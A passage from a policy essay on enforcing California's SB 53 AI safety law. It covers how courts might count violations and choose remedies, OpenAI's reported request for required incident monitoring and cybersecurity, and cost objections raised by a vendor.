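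How courts count violations affects this incentive. If they count each broken safeguard, a company that lists five precautions separately risks five times the penalty of one that describes them in a single vague sentence. Counting violations by model avoids rewarding the vaguer company. The court could still impose a larger penalty, up to the maximum, on a developer that ignored all five precautions.

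An order to complete a skipped test should discourage developers from making promises less than a large fine would, because a developer that intends to run the test loses little if a court can order it to. An order to withdraw a popular model could cost a company far more in lost sales than any penalty under SB 53, and the company might respond by making no promises that could lead to such an order. It would make sense to reserve withdrawal for deliberate breaches or cases where the model is dangerous without the missing safeguard. A smaller penalty would usually be enough for an honest mistake that the company reported and corrected.

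Legislators can also reduce the problem by requiring some safeguards directly. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. As reported, the proposal covered developers' duties but not the remedies a court could order for a breach. But a statutory duty to monitor models would apply even if a developer left monitoring out of its framework, so the state could raise the penalty for failing to monitor without giving developers a reason to promise less.

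The main objection to the proposal is its cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford the staff and technology to comply. That concern is limited while the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though Kimura was also thinking of a future extension to smaller ones. Pipeline operators already follow a similar combination of federal minimum standards and their own manuals. This combination lets a company promise more than the minimum, but stops it from avoiding the most important precautions by writing a weaker document.
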